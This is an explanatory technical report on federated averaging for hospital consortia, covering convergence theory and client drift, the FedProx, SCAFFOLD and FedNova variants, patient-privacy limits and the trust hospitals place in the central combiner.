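# Federated averaging across hospitals: convergence, patient privacy and trust in the central combiner

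## How hospitals train one neural network by averaging weights

Federated averaging trains one neural network on data that several organisations hold separately. Each organisation trains a copy of the network on its own records and sends the trained copy, but not the records, to a central server. The server averages the copies into a new shared network and sends it back to the organisations, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017). Hospitals have since adopted it, and *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, a review from August 2026, still treats it as the baseline algorithm in biomedical work.

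Advocates of federated averaging claim that it converges to a good model, that it keeps patients' data private, and that hospitals can trust the central server. In this report, "combiner" means both that server and the organisation running it, though much of the literature uses "aggregator". To judge any of these claims, readers need to know what happens in one cycle of training, especially what information leaves each hospital.

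### Why hospitals do not simply pool their records

One hospital rarely sees enough patients to train a good model. In *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026) give the example of cancer in the United States, which had more than two million new cases in 2025. California, the state with the most, sees only about a tenth of them, and any single hospital sees far fewer. For rare diseases, even a whole country's records are often too few, as Jacquemin (2026) notes in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*. The data must also be varied. A tumour detector needs examples of the full range of anatomies, diseases and scan types, according to *The future of digital health with federated learning* (Rieke, Hancox and colleagues, 2020). A model trained on only a few sites can learn patterns specific to their patients or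 scanner manufacturer and do worse elsewhere.

Ellrott and colleagues list three obstacles to copying all the hospitals' data into one database. One site bears all the storage and computing costs, the partners have to negotiate many data-sharing agreements, and a single break-in exposes the data of every partner's patients.

Anonymising the records first does not solve this problem. Rieke and colleagues point out that removing names and birth dates is often not enough, since a few remaining details can identify a patient, and that a person's face can be reconstructed from a CT or MRI scan. Once a hospital has shared data, it also has no practical way to get them back from everyone who had access. A well-curated dataset takes years of work and may have commercial value, which makes its owner less willing to give it away.

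### Some terms and two scores

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on examples with known answers. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope is how steeply the loss rises as its weight increases. A training step moves every weight a little in the direction opposite to its slope, and the learning rate sets how far.

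A batch is the group of examples used for one gradient calculation, and a "full batch" is the whole dataset. An epoch is one pass through that dataset. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using the mean and spread of the current batch and keeps running averages of both for later use. These networks therefore store some statistics of the local data quite directly.

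Medical studies of federated averaging mostly report one of two scores. AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits yes-or-no predictions. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The Dice score suits tasks where the model outlines something, such as a tumour on a scan. It is twice the area of overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. If a radiologist marks 120 pixels, the model marks 80, and 70 pixels are marked by both, the Dice score is 140/200, or 0.70.

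### One round, step by step

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a round, which is one full cycle of training, into five stages. The combiner first selects the participants, usually all the hospitals. It sends each one the current weights and a training program. Each hospital runs the program on its own records, which changes the weights of its copy. The combiner then collects the results and averages them. Finally, it replaces the shared network with the average.

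The average gives more say to hospitals with more data. If hospital k trains on nₖ records and returns the weights wₖ, and n is the number of records at all hospitals together, the new shared weights are

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

The combiner averages each network weight separately, counting each hospital in proportion to its number of patients. For example, if three hospitals with 600, 300 and 100 patients return values of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.20 for one weight after local training, its new value is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.30 + 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.56, compared with 0.50 for a plain average.

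In some systems, hospitals send updates instead of weights. An update is the hospital's new weight minus the weight it received. If the weight was 0.40 when the round began, the three updates are +0.10, +0.40 and −0.20. Their weighted average is +0.16, so the new value is again 0.56. Sending weights or updates makes no difference to privacy either, because the combiner sent out the 0.40 and can subtract it from any weight a hospital returns to get the update.

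The weighting by nₖ follows from McMahan and colleagues' goal of minimising the average loss over all examples, regardless of which hospital holds them. That goal counts every patient equally, so the model from the hospital with 600 patients counts six times as much in the average as the model from the one with 100. A consortium might prefer to count every hospital equally, but it would then be training towards a different model.

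### One local step and many

In the simplest version each hospital takes just one step per round, using its full batch. Hospital k starts from the shared weights w, calculates the gradient gₖ of its own average loss, and returns w − ηgₖ, where η is the learning rate. The combiner's weighted average of these is

w − η Σₖ (nₖ / n) gₖ

The sum in that expression is exactly the gradient of the loss over all patients, because the gradient of a weighted average is the weighted average of the gradients. So the result is the same set of weights that one step of ordinary gradient descent would have produced on the pooled records. McMahan and colleagues call this special case FederatedSGD, or FedSGD. Whatever mathematicians know about gradient descent applies to it unchanged. (Batch normalisation breaks the equality, since the network's output for one patient then depends on who else is in the batch.)

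FedSGD generates a lot of traffic because every participant must exchange a full set of weights at every step, and neural networks need many steps. McMahan and colleagues mention an earlier digit-recognition network that took 50,000. To reduce this traffic, their federated averaging method (FedAvg) lets each participant take many steps before the weights are averaged. The number of local steps per round is the number of epochs times nₖ, divided by the batch size. With five epochs and batches of ten, the hospital with 600 patients takes 300 steps per round and the hospital with 100 patients takes 50. In McMahan and colleagues' simulations, FedAvg cut the number of rounds by a factor of roughly ten to a hundred.

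When hospitals train for more than one step before averaging, the average of the returned copies no longer matches any step on the pooled records, because from the second step onwards each hospital calculates its gradient at weights that no other hospital has. Each copy moves towards the model that is best for its own hospital's patients, which is called client drift. Drift does little harm when the hospitals' data are similar, because the copies move in much the same direction, but differences in scanners, patients or disease rates (heterogeneous data) make the copies diverge. According to Rieke and colleagues, more local training weakens the guarantee that the procedure minimises the shared loss at all.

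At the extreme, each hospital could train its model to completion and the models could be averaged just once. McMahan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, in the worst case, this average is no better than a single participant's model, even when the loss is bowl-shaped and all participants draw their data from the same source.

### Why the copies must start from the same weights

It is a little surprising that averaging networks works at all, because the neurons inside a layer have no fixed order. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, does not change what the network computes, so a layer of L neurons has L! equivalent orderings. *Federated Learning with Matched Averaging* (2020) shows with a few lines of algebra why this rules out naive averaging. The average of two different orderings is not an ordering, and two separately trained networks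 will very probably have settled on different ones.

Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that computes a different one. For example, suppose networks A and B each have one input, x, and two hidden neurons that pass on positive signals and turn negative ones into zero. In network A, the incoming weights are 1 and −1, and both outgoing weights are 1. It returns x when x is positive and −x when x is negative, so it computes the absolute value. Network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, with incoming weights −1 and 1, so it also computes the absolute value. Averaging A and B makes both incoming weights 0, and the resulting network returns zero for every input.

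McMahan and colleagues tested weight averaging on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained two copies of a network with 199,210 weights, each on its own 600 images, for 240 steps, about when the copies began to fit their own images at the expense of others. They then mixed the two sets of weights in 50 proportions and measured the loss of each mixture on the full training set. Averaging produced a bad model when the copies had started from different random weights. When they had started from the same random weights, the half-and-half average had a clearly lower loss than either copy.

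Newer experiments tie the failure to the ordering of the neurons. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, divided 10,000 digit images among 50, 100 or 200 simulated participants and trained a network for each one independently. They ran a similar test with small colour photographs. Plain averaging left the loss near 2.30 in most cases, the same as giving all ten possible answers equal odds. They then reordered the neurons so that the networks matched as closely as possible, and averaged again. On the digits, the new average beat the typical individual network, even with 200 participants holding 50 images each, but did worse than a network trained on the pooled images. Rescaling the neurons without reordering them did not fix the average.

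Federated averaging avoids the problem because the combiner sends every hospital the same weights at the start of each round. McMahan and colleagues' intuition is that neurons in the same position keep matching roles as long as the copies' weights do not diverge too far before the next averaging. Their experiment supports this only for two copies trained on random samples of the same digits, which is an easier case than two hospitals with different scanners.

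### Millions of phones, a handful of hospitals

The method's designers had phones in mind. They expected far more participants than examples per participant, upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less, and devices that would take part only while charging on free wi-fi. They added the extra local steps to reduce communication. A hospital federation is quite different, and the table lists the differences Avent and colleagues describe.

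| | Phones | Hospitals and similar organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | up to 10 billion | typically 2 to 100 |
| Participation | 50 to 5,000 devices per round, each likely to take part only once | each can take part in every round |
| Reliability | 5% or more expected to drop out of a round | relatively reliable |
| Identity | server cannot address a particular device | server knows each participant by name |
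| Usual bottleneck | communication | computation or communication |

The proportions have not changed much since then. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) also gives two to a hundred organisations for one setting and potentially millions of devices for the other.

Hospitals have some advantages over phones. Rieke and colleagues note that hospitals have powerful computers and fast, dependable networks, so they can train larger models and exchange more information. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of federations between organisations, mostly in healthcare and finance, and few called communication a major challenge. A hospital also has many patients, while a phone has one user, though one interviewee spoke of only dozens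 to perhaps low hundreds of records per institution.

Having few participants makes privacy harder to protect. When phones train a model together, the combiner averages each phone's update with hundreds of others, and the phone may never take part again. In a federation of five hospitals, the combiner receives updates from the same five named institutions every round and can follow each one's contributions over time.

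### What the privacy claim says

The original claim, from McMahan and colleagues, is that the training data never leave the participant, and that the updates sent out can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. They add that the updates can and should be short-lived, since nobody needs them once the combiner has applied them.

The first part is a fact about the design. The "never more" in the second part follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that a calculation on some data cannot add information about those data. This limit is correct but very loose, since an update that revealed every record in the hospital would still satisfy it. The claim that matters to a patient is "generally much less", which the theorem does not establish, because how much less depends on the network, the batch and the number of local steps.

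In a footnote, McMahan and colleagues describe how an update can reveal private data. If a language model has one input for each word in the dictionary, and the update is a single gradient, the gradient's non-zero entries reveal exactly which words the user typed. A hospital model with one input per diagnosis code would have the same weakness. They expected dense image networks to be harder to attack, "though attacks are still possible". Later researchers did reconstruct patient images from updates.

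Avent and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2017 paper, say outright that the basic method comes with no formal guarantee of privacy. Jacquemin concludes the same for European healthcare, and adds that many of the assurances people associate with federated learning come from extra safeguards added to it. Ellrott and colleagues describe the method as moving risk and accountability elsewhere. Much of both moves to the combiner, and the 2017 paper acknowledged that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required."

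### What hospitals trust the combiner with

In every round of the basic method, each hospital sends the combiner a complete set of weights, labeled with the hospital's name, and the record count that the formula needs, but no patient records. The combiner also has the weights it sent out, so it can calculate every hospital's update from every round.

Either on its own or on behalf of the consortium, the central combiner's operator also chooses the network's design, the starting weights, the learning rate and the number of local steps. It writes the training program that the hospitals run on their own machines, next to their patient data. It also monitors the results and decides when to stop training. Avent and colleagues leave that decision to the discretion of the engineer in charge.

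Kuo and colleagues found that in every deployment they came across, a single trusted coordinator handled contracts, the admission of members, averaging and monitoring. This was usually the member leading the consortium, sometimes with a software company sharing the work. *Federated learning frameworks*, a 2026 paper on software for biomedical research, notes that the server can be at a neutral site or inside one of the participating hospitals. If a participating hospital hosts the server, it sees every other hospital's updates, while the others see only the average. For groups that need stricter separation, Rieke and colleagues describe using an independent "honest broker", which costs more and slows the work down.

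The hospitals are trusting this party with four separate things.

The combiner's first duty is confidentiality. It must not study the updates for information about patients, pass them on, or keep them longer than necessary. A hospital cannot confirm that a file on someone else's server has been deleted.

The hospitals must also trust the combiner to calculate the average correctly. In the worked example, the hospital that returned 0.20 gets 0.56 back. It does not know what the other two sent, so it cannot tell whether 0.56 is correct, the result of a programming error, or made up.

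Some choices also affect fairness between hospitals. One is how to weight the sites. The example gives 0.56 with the patient-weighted formula and 0.50 with equal weights, and the smallest hospital would prefer equal weights. Another is when to stop training, because the best round for the federation as a whole may not be the best for a particular member. Rieke and colleagues therefore advise members to agree on what counts as the best model before training starts. A third choice, who receives the final model, is contentious because those who contribute the least data often gain the most. Kuo and colleagues report that federations commonly settle this by admitting members of similar size, asking for roughly equal contributions and giving everyone the model. They also heard that in larger consortia an inner circle of more experienced organisations makes the decisions, so the terms may reflect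 what that circle considers fair.

The last is availability, because training stops for every hospital if the combiner goes down. Avent and colleagues and Kuo and colleagues both warn of this single point of failure. Hospitals can remove the server by exchanging weights directly with one another, but Avent and colleagues observe that someone must still decide which model to train and with what settings, and must find the fault when training goes wrong.

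These collaborations currently rely mostly on law. Everyone Kuo and colleagues interviewed said their projects ran under contracts between organisations with established relationships. A contract gives a hospital recourse after a breach but doesn't stop a curious employee from opening a file.

### Two kinds of untrustworthy combiner

Security researchers model a misbehaving combiner in two ways. An honest-but-curious (or "semi-honest") combiner follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious combiner may also depart from the protocol, for example by altering the model it sends out or returning a false average. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) describes a subtler attack, in which the combiner sends different weights to different participants and learns about their data from the differences in what they send back.

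Neither the honest-but-curious model nor the malicious one requires the organisation itself to have bad intentions. Avent and colleagues define the adversary as anyone with full administrative access to the server, whether they hold it legitimately or broke in. A respected university hospital with one dishonest administrator is an honest-but-curious combiner as long as that person only reads what is on the server, but becomes a malicious one if the administrator or an intruder starts changing things.

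An honest-but-curious combiner violates only the first of the four kinds of trust. A malicious one can violate any of them, and it can also extract more about patients than it could by reading alone, because it controls what the hospitals compute. It runs some risk of discovery, because hospitals that compared the models they received would notice if these differed. An honest-but-curious combiner sends only correct messages, so the hospitals cannot detect it from what they receive.

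## Mathematical proofs about whether averaging converges

Federated averaging converges if the shared weights settle over successive rounds. The resulting model can still be worse than one from pooled training, meaning ordinary training on all the hospitals' records in one place. Mathematicians have worked out when this happens, how large the error can get and which changes to the method remove it, though most of their proofs cover loss functions much simpler than a neural network's.

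### Two hospitals and one weight

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and two hospitals count equally in the average. Hospital A's loss is 0.5w², which is lowest at w = 0. Hospital B's loss is 2(w − 10)², which is lowest at w = 10. The average of the two losses is lowest at w = 8 rather than at the halfway point, 5, because B's loss curves upwards four times as sharply as A's.

At w = 8, A's gradient is w = 8 and B's is 4(w − 10) = −8. With a step size (or learning rate) of 0.1, one local step moves A's copy down to 7.2 and B's up to 8.8. The average is still 8, so federated averaging with one local step stays at the right answer.

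At the second local step, the two gradients no longer cancel. A's gradient is now 7.2, but B's has shrunk to −4.8 because B's copy has covered a larger share of the distance to its own optimum. The copies move to 6.48 and 9.28, and their average falls to 7.88. This effect is called client drift.

A little algebra shows where the slipping stops. Each local step multiplies A's weight by 0.9 and B's distance from 10 by 0.6. After s local steps A returns 0.9ˢw and B returns 10 + 0.6ˢ(w − 10). The procedure settles where the average of these two equals w, which gives

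w = 10(1 − 0.6ˢ) / [(1 − 0.9ˢ) + (1 − 0.6ˢ)]

| Local steps per round | Where w settles | Average loss there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 6.93 | 21.4 |
| 20 | 5.32 | 29.0 |
| no limit | 5.00 | 31.3 |

With enough local steps, each hospital reaches its own optimum in every round, so the combiner can only return the plain average of the two optima, 0 and 10.

Extra local steps help at first. Starting from w = 0, five steps per round reach 6.84 after four rounds, while one step per round reaches only 5.47. The one-step version overtakes in round seven and continues toward 8. *Faster to the Wrong Answer* (2026) derives the exact error of resting points like these for hospitals that use full batches, given a limit on the typical size of their gradients at the best shared weights (8 in this example). It credits the trade-off itself to a 2021 analysis by Charles and Konečný.

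The error comes from the difference in curvature, not the distance between the two optima. If the losses were 0.5w² and 0.5(w − 10)², each local step would move both copies the same fraction of the way to their optima. The averaged weight would settle at 5, which minimizes the average loss, for any number of local steps.

### A guarantee for bowl-shaped losses

Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*, proved a convergence rate without assuming that the participants' data look alike. They made four assumptions:

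- Each hospital's loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the weights move.
- Each loss is strongly convex. It curves upwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature μ, so it has a single lowest point.
- Gradients from small batches scatter around hospital k's true gradient with a variance of at most σₖ².
- The average squared size of those batch gradients never exceeds G².

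The fourth assumption is hard to reconcile with the second, since the gradients of a strongly convex loss grow without limit far from its lowest point. The fourth assumption can hold only over the parameter values reached during training.

Let F be the average loss over all patients, F* its lowest possible value, pₖ hospital k's share of the patients, s the number of local steps, and T the total number of steps each hospital takes over all rounds. If every hospital takes part in every round, then

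expected F after T steps − F* ≤ κ/(γ + T − 1) × (2B/μ + μγD²/2)

where B = Σₖ pₖ²σₖ² + 6LΓ + 8(s − 1)²G²

Here κ is L/μ, γ is the larger of 8κ and s, and D² is the expected squared distance from the starting weights to the best ones. Once T is large, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, so the error goes to zero.

Each of the three parts of B comes from a different source of error. The first is batch noise, and noise added for privacy would act similarly. The second depends on Γ, which measures heterogeneity as the gap between F* and the average of the lowest losses each hospital could reach alone. In the two-hospital example Γ is 20, because each hospital could reduce its own loss to zero but the best shared weight leaves an average loss of 20. The third comes from taking more than one local step per round, so it vanishes when s is 1. Going from five local steps to twenty makes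 it about 23 times larger. If the number of rounds is fixed, T also grows fourfold, but that part of the bound is still between five and six times larger.

The theorem requires a step size that shrinks during training, equal to 2/(μ(γ + t)) at step t. Li and colleagues showed that the step size has to shrink in some way. They constructed a regression problem on which federated averaging with a small fixed step size η, full batches and more than one local step settles at a distance from the optimum proportional to (s − 1)η. The two-hospital example behaves the same way. Cutting the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the five-step resting point from 6.93 to 7.90.

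Small steps reduce the bias because the gradient hardly changes along a short path. A hospital that takes five tiny steps ends up almost where one step five times as long would end, and averaging single steps from each hospital is the same as gradient descent on the pooled records. Small steps also slow convergence. Each round removes about two-thirds of the remaining distance to the resting point at a step size of 0.1, but only 12% at 0.01. Shrinking the step size over the rounds allows fast progress early and removes the bias later.

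The bound also limits the number of local steps to roughly the square root of T. Below that limit, the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy falls and then rises as s grows. Li and colleagues looked for this pattern with logistic regression, a simple convex model, on handwritten digits and synthetic data. They found it on the datasets where participants held unequal amounts of data, but not on the balanced digits, and they did not explain why.

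### How much drift can cost

An upper bound like Li and colleagues' leaves open whether a better proof could show that drift is harmless. Lower bounds rule this out by giving examples of problems on which the method must do badly.

In *SCAFFOLD*, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) proved a lower bound on the error of federated averaging under the conditions most favourable to hospitals, with full batches and every participant present in every round. They measured heterogeneity by how much the participants' gradients differ, and their constant G describes the difference that remains even where the average gradient is zero. For any G and any strong convexity constant μ, there are losses on which federated averaging with two or more local steps still has an error of at least order G²/(μR²) after R rounds. At that rate, making the error a hundred times smaller takes about ten times as many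 rounds. Ordinary gradient descent, which is federated averaging with one full-batch step, needs only a fixed number of extra rounds for each hundredfold improvement.

Their experiments followed the same pattern. They divided images of handwritten characters among 100 participants, trained a logistic regression with a fifth of the participants in each round, and counted the rounds needed to reach 50% accuracy. When they sorted the images by label, so that participants held very different characters, a single full-batch step per round took 317 rounds. Federated averaging took 258 rounds with one local epoch, 428 with five and 711 with ten, and with twenty it had not reached 50% after 1,000 rounds. When they shuffled the images instead, federated averaging took 83, 10, 6 and 4 rounds with the same numbers of epochs.

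Mini-batch SGD is a fairer comparison for local steps. Each hospital does as many gradient calculations as in federated averaging, but does them all at the shared weights, and the combiner averages the results to take a single, more accurate step. The hospitals' copies of the model can't drift apart because they don't change before the averaging. *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) gives a tight lower bound for federated averaging on convex losses when the only assumption about heterogeneity is a limit on how much the gradients differ. Under that assumption alone, no one can prove that local steps have an advantage, and an accelerated form of mini-batch SGD is the best possible method.

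### The case that these bounds are too pessimistic

In practice, federated averaging often works well on data that these bounds treat as difficult. Wang, Das and colleagues (2022), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, attribute the mismatch to the way theorists measure heterogeneity. The usual proofs add up the squared size of every participant's drift, so two equal drifts in opposite directions both add to the total, even though they cancel when the combiner averages them.

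They proposed measuring the drift that remains after the participants' opposing updates cancel, which they call the average drift at optimum, ρ. Every participant starts at the best shared weights and takes its local steps, and the resulting copies are averaged. ρ is the distance the average has moved, divided by the step size times the number of steps. In the two-hospital example with five local steps, A's copy goes from 8 to 4.72 and B's from 8 to 9.84. The average moves to 7.28, so ρ is 0.72/0.5, or about 1.4, although each hospital's gradient at the start had size 8. If the curvatures were equal, ρ would be exactly zero, however far apart the optima were.

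For strongly convex losses and full batches, the squared distance from the best weights provably falls exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor proportional to ρ². If ρ is near zero, federated averaging converges as fast on heterogeneous data as on identical data, and local steps can make it faster than gradient descent.

In measurements on handwritten characters and on next-word prediction for posts from StackOverflow, a programming forum, ρ was close to zero. At two points during training on the characters, the usual bound was about ten times larger than the quantity it was meant to limit. Neither dataset is medical, and two features of hospital federations weaken the argument. First, the theoretical example assumes that the same input leads to the same label everywhere, apart from random noise, which is false if radiologists at two hospitals draw tumour borders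 differently. Second, the cancelling depends on having many participants. In the example, with M participants holding n records each, ρ shrinks like 1/√(nM), while the usual measure shrinks like 1/√n. The extra √M is a factor of only about 2.2 for five hospitals, far less than for thousands of phones.

Newer theory supports part of this reply by identifying curvature as the thing that matters. Patel, Stich and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Smoothness Constant?*, compared federated averaging with mini-batch SGD on all smooth convex losses, including those with flat regions. Without batch noise, and leaving out constant factors, their bounds on the error after R rounds are

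mini-batch SGD: HD²/R

federated averaging: HD²/(sR) + [(Hτ²)^(1/3) D² + (Hζ²D⁴)^(1/3)] / R^(2/3)

H is the largest curvature of any hospital's loss, D is an upper bound on the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, τ is the typical difference between a hospital's curvature and the average, and ζ is the typical size of the hospitals' gradients at the best shared weights. Local steps make the first term of the federated averaging bound s times smaller than the whole bound for mini-batch SGD, but drift adds the other terms.

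Local steps do better when τ is below about H/√R and ζ is below about HD/√R, so the longer a federation trains, the more alike its hospitals must be for local steps to keep their advantage. Over 100 rounds, the hospitals' curvatures can differ by only about a tenth of H. In the two-hospital example, τ is 1.5 and H is 4, so the advantage should last about seven rounds. That matches the round in which the one-step version overtook, though partly by luck, since the formula omits constants.

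Patel and colleagues also proved a lower bound that matches their upper bounds in most noise-free cases. One worst-case example in the proof shows that hospitals can drift even when their losses have the same shape. The two hospitals share a loss that curves twice as sharply to the right of zero as to the left, but they add opposite slopes to it. Local training then moves their copies of the model to different sides of zero, where the curvatures differ. The upper and lower bounds still differ for some combinations of τ and ζ. *Federated Learning with Uncertainty Quantification on Pseudo Label Exchange* (2026) still describes the effect of heterogeneous data on federated averaging as "not fully settled".

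### What the proofs promise for neural networks

A neural network's loss is not convex and has many valleys, ridges and flat stretches. The general convergence proofs for such losses guarantee only that federated averaging finds a stationary point, which is a set of weights where the gradient is zero. The loss may not be at its lowest there.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, give a typical result. They assume that losses are smooth and that batch noise and the differences between hospitals' gradients are limited. If m hospitals each take s steps per round for R rounds, with a suitably small step size, the smallest squared gradient over all the rounds shrinks roughly like 1/√(msR) once R is large, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves it. Sun, Li and Wang (2021), in *Decentralized Federated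 Averaging*, proved a similar bound for a version with no combiner, in which participants exchange weights only with their neighbours. Their bound applies to the average of all the participants' models, which no participant necessarily holds.

A stationary point can be a useless diagnostic model. One example is a network whose hidden neurons output zero when their input is zero, with all its weights set to zero and the constant in its final layer set so that the network gives every patient the overall disease rate. The gradient is then zero, but the model cannot tell a sick patient from a healthy one, and its AUC is 0.5. Training that starts from random weights is unlikely to end there, but the theorems do not rule it out.

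A model can reach a stationary point and still fail at one small hospital or on patients it has not seen, because the gradient is that of the average training loss. The bound also applies to the best round, which the combiner cannot identify unless it measures the full gradient in every round. Many networks violate the smoothness assumption, because neurons that output zero for negative inputs put kinks in the loss.

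The general guarantees for training a neural network on pooled data also only cover convergence to a stationary point, so the theory cannot settle whether federated averaging or pooled training finds the better network. It can compare their speed. *Local SGD and Federated Averaging Through the Lens of Time Complexity* (2025) proves that on heterogeneous, non-convex problems, two methods that use local steps, federated averaging and a corrected version of it called SCAFFOLD, take longer than mini-batch SGD when the target gradient is small and the participants are many. Hospital federations have few participants, so this result may matter less for them than for phones.

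### FedProx: a penalty for moving away

The simplest way to limit drift is to keep each hospital's copy close to the shared weights it received. FedProx, introduced in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (2018), does this by adding a penalty to each hospital's loss equal to λ/2 times the squared distance between the copy and those weights. It also lets a slow hospital return its copy after fewer steps.

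In the two-hospital example, suppose each hospital trains until it minimises its penalised loss. Without a penalty, the shared weight settles at 5. It settles at 6.15 with λ = 1 and at 7.59 with λ = 10, but no finite penalty brings it to 8. Stronger penalties also slow training. Each round removes 65% of the remaining distance to the settling point when λ is 1, but only 19% when λ is 10.

FedProx's proved gains are modest. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that its original convergence proof assumes full batches and hospitals similar enough that each one's gradient is zero wherever the average gradient is zero. The two-hospital example violates the similarity assumption, since the gradients are 8 and −8 at the best shared weight. Where the assumption holds, federated averaging has the same rate, so FedProx has no theoretical advantage.

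### SCAFFOLD: correcting each hospital's direction

SCAFFOLD leaves the copies free to move but changes where they go. Each hospital i keeps an estimate cᵢ of its own gradient, and the combiner keeps the average of these estimates, c. A local step then becomes

w ← w − η(gᵢ − cᵢ + c)

where gᵢ is the hospital's current gradient. Subtracting cᵢ removes the hospital's own pull, and adding c puts the federation's pull in its place. After each round, the hospital can reset cᵢ to the average of the gradients it calculated during that round. At w = 8 in the example, cᵢ is 8 for A and −8 for B, and c is 0. Both corrected gradients are zero, so neither copy moves, whatever the number of local steps.

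Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, with suitable step sizes, SCAFFOLD converges however much the hospitals' data differ. When the losses are strongly convex and all hospitals participate, it needs at most a constant factor more rounds than mini-batch SGD. For non-convex losses, they proved that it converges to a stationary point.

Local steps bring a further gain when the hospitals' curvatures are similar, but the proof covers only quadratic losses, which are parabolas in many dimensions. If the largest curvature is β and no hospital's curvature differs from the average by more than δ, the best number of local steps is about β/δ, and more steps add computing time without any benefit. For the two hospitals, the best number is 4/1.5, or about three.

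The correction requires each hospital to store cᵢ between rounds and, in the original version, to send a second list of numbers as long as the list of weights. *Stochastic Controlled Averaging for Federated Learning with Communication Compression* (2023) gives an equivalent version in which each hospital uploads only one list.

Batch noise also leaves an error that the correction does not remove. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) gives a new analysis in which the speed-up is proportional to the number of participants. It also shows how an error in the final weights feeds back into the corrections through the differences in curvature. *Characterizing Client-Independent Stationary Bias for SCAFFOLD and FedAvg in Federated Learning* (2026) finds that part of the bias from noisy local steps remains however many participants join, even when SCAFFOLD has removed the drift caused by their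 different data. The hospitals can reduce this bias by taking smaller steps.

### FedNova: unequal numbers of steps

The bounds so far mostly assume that every hospital takes the same number of local steps. Usually, though, each hospital trains for the same number of epochs, so one with more patients takes more steps. That hospital has more influence on the average both because its copy of the model gets more weight and because that copy has moved further from the shared starting point.

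In their 2020 paper, Wang and colleagues proved that when hospitals take different numbers of steps, federated averaging minimises the wrong average loss. Hospital k's effective weight is proportional to its intended weight pₖ times its number of steps. With equal epochs and batch sizes, this makes its effective weight proportional to the square of its number of patients. In the previous section's example, three hospitals with 600, 300 and 100 patients took 300, 150 and 50 steps per round. Their intended weights are 60%, 30% and 10%, but their effective weights are 78%, 20% and 2%.

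More rounds and smaller steps do not remove this error. Wang and colleagues showed that the squared gradient of the intended loss can stay above a floor proportional to χ²κ². Here κ² measures how much the hospitals' gradients differ, and χ² measures the mismatch between the intended and effective weights. For these three hospitals χ² is 0.38, and the smallest hospital contributes about three-quarters of that.

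Their remedy, FedNova, divides each hospital's update by its number of steps before averaging, then multiplies the result by the average number of steps. The update from the hospital with 600 patients then counts 0.77 times as much as before, and the update from the hospital with 100 patients counts 4.6 times as much. They proved that FedNova reaches a stationary point of the intended loss even if each hospital's number of steps changes between rounds. In a test on small colour photographs, with 16 participants taking between 16 and 408 steps per round, FedNova raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.3%.

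FedNova does not eliminate ordinary client drift. When every hospital takes the same number of steps, it is identical to federated averaging, so training in the first example's two hospitals would still settle at 6.93 with a fixed step size of 0.1. FedNova's convergence proof relies on using a smaller step size for longer training runs.

### Which assumptions hospitals meet

Hospitals meet the assumption of full participation better than they meet the other assumptions. Many of the bounds contain an extra error term for participants missing from a round, and this term disappears when every hospital takes part. Regular participation also helps SCAFFOLD, because a hospital that takes part in every round has a recent control variate cᵢ.

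Assuming equal numbers of steps is much less realistic, because hospitals differ in size. A consortium can meet the assumption by fixing the number of steps, but a large hospital then uses only some of its records in each round. Alternatively, the consortium can use FedNova. SCAFFOLD's proof also assumes equal steps. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, a closely related method diverged when the numbers of steps varied at random. They recommend combining corrections like SCAFFOLD's with FedNova's averaging.

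The training loss for a logistic regression risk score is strongly convex if it includes the common penalty on large weights, so Li and colleagues' guarantee can apply. The loss for an image network is not strongly convex, and batch normalisation breaks the further assumption that batch gradients are correct on average.

The hospitals cannot know in advance how heterogeneous their data are, as the theorems define it, but they can test a finished model for drift. Each hospital calculates one full-batch gradient at the final weights, and the combiner averages them. In the example, at w = 6.93, A's gradient is 6.9 and B's is −12.3. The average is −2.7, so the pooled loss would still fall if w increased. Running another ordinary round to see whether the weights change would not reveal this, because at a resting point the hospitals' copies average back to where they started.

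If the test finds drift, the hospitals can finish with some rounds in which each hospital takes only one local step. In the example, this would move the weight from 6.93 to 8. It requires more communication, which is less of a burden for hospitals than for phones.

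## Simulated federations compared with pooled data

Researchers who already hold all the data can measure how good a neural network federated averaging will find, which the proofs do not establish. They divide the records among simulated hospitals and run every hospital and the combiner on their own computers. They train one model by federated averaging, one on the pooled records and one on each hospital's records alone, then test all the models on patients excluded from training.

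Only a simulated federation allows a clean comparison with pooled training, because the members of a real federation usually cannot pool their records. In *Federated learning improves site performance in multicenter deep learning without data sharing*, Sarma, Harmon and colleagues (2021) trained a prostate-outlining network across three American institutions. The shared model had a better overall score than any single institution's model, but nobody knows how a model trained on pooled data would have done.

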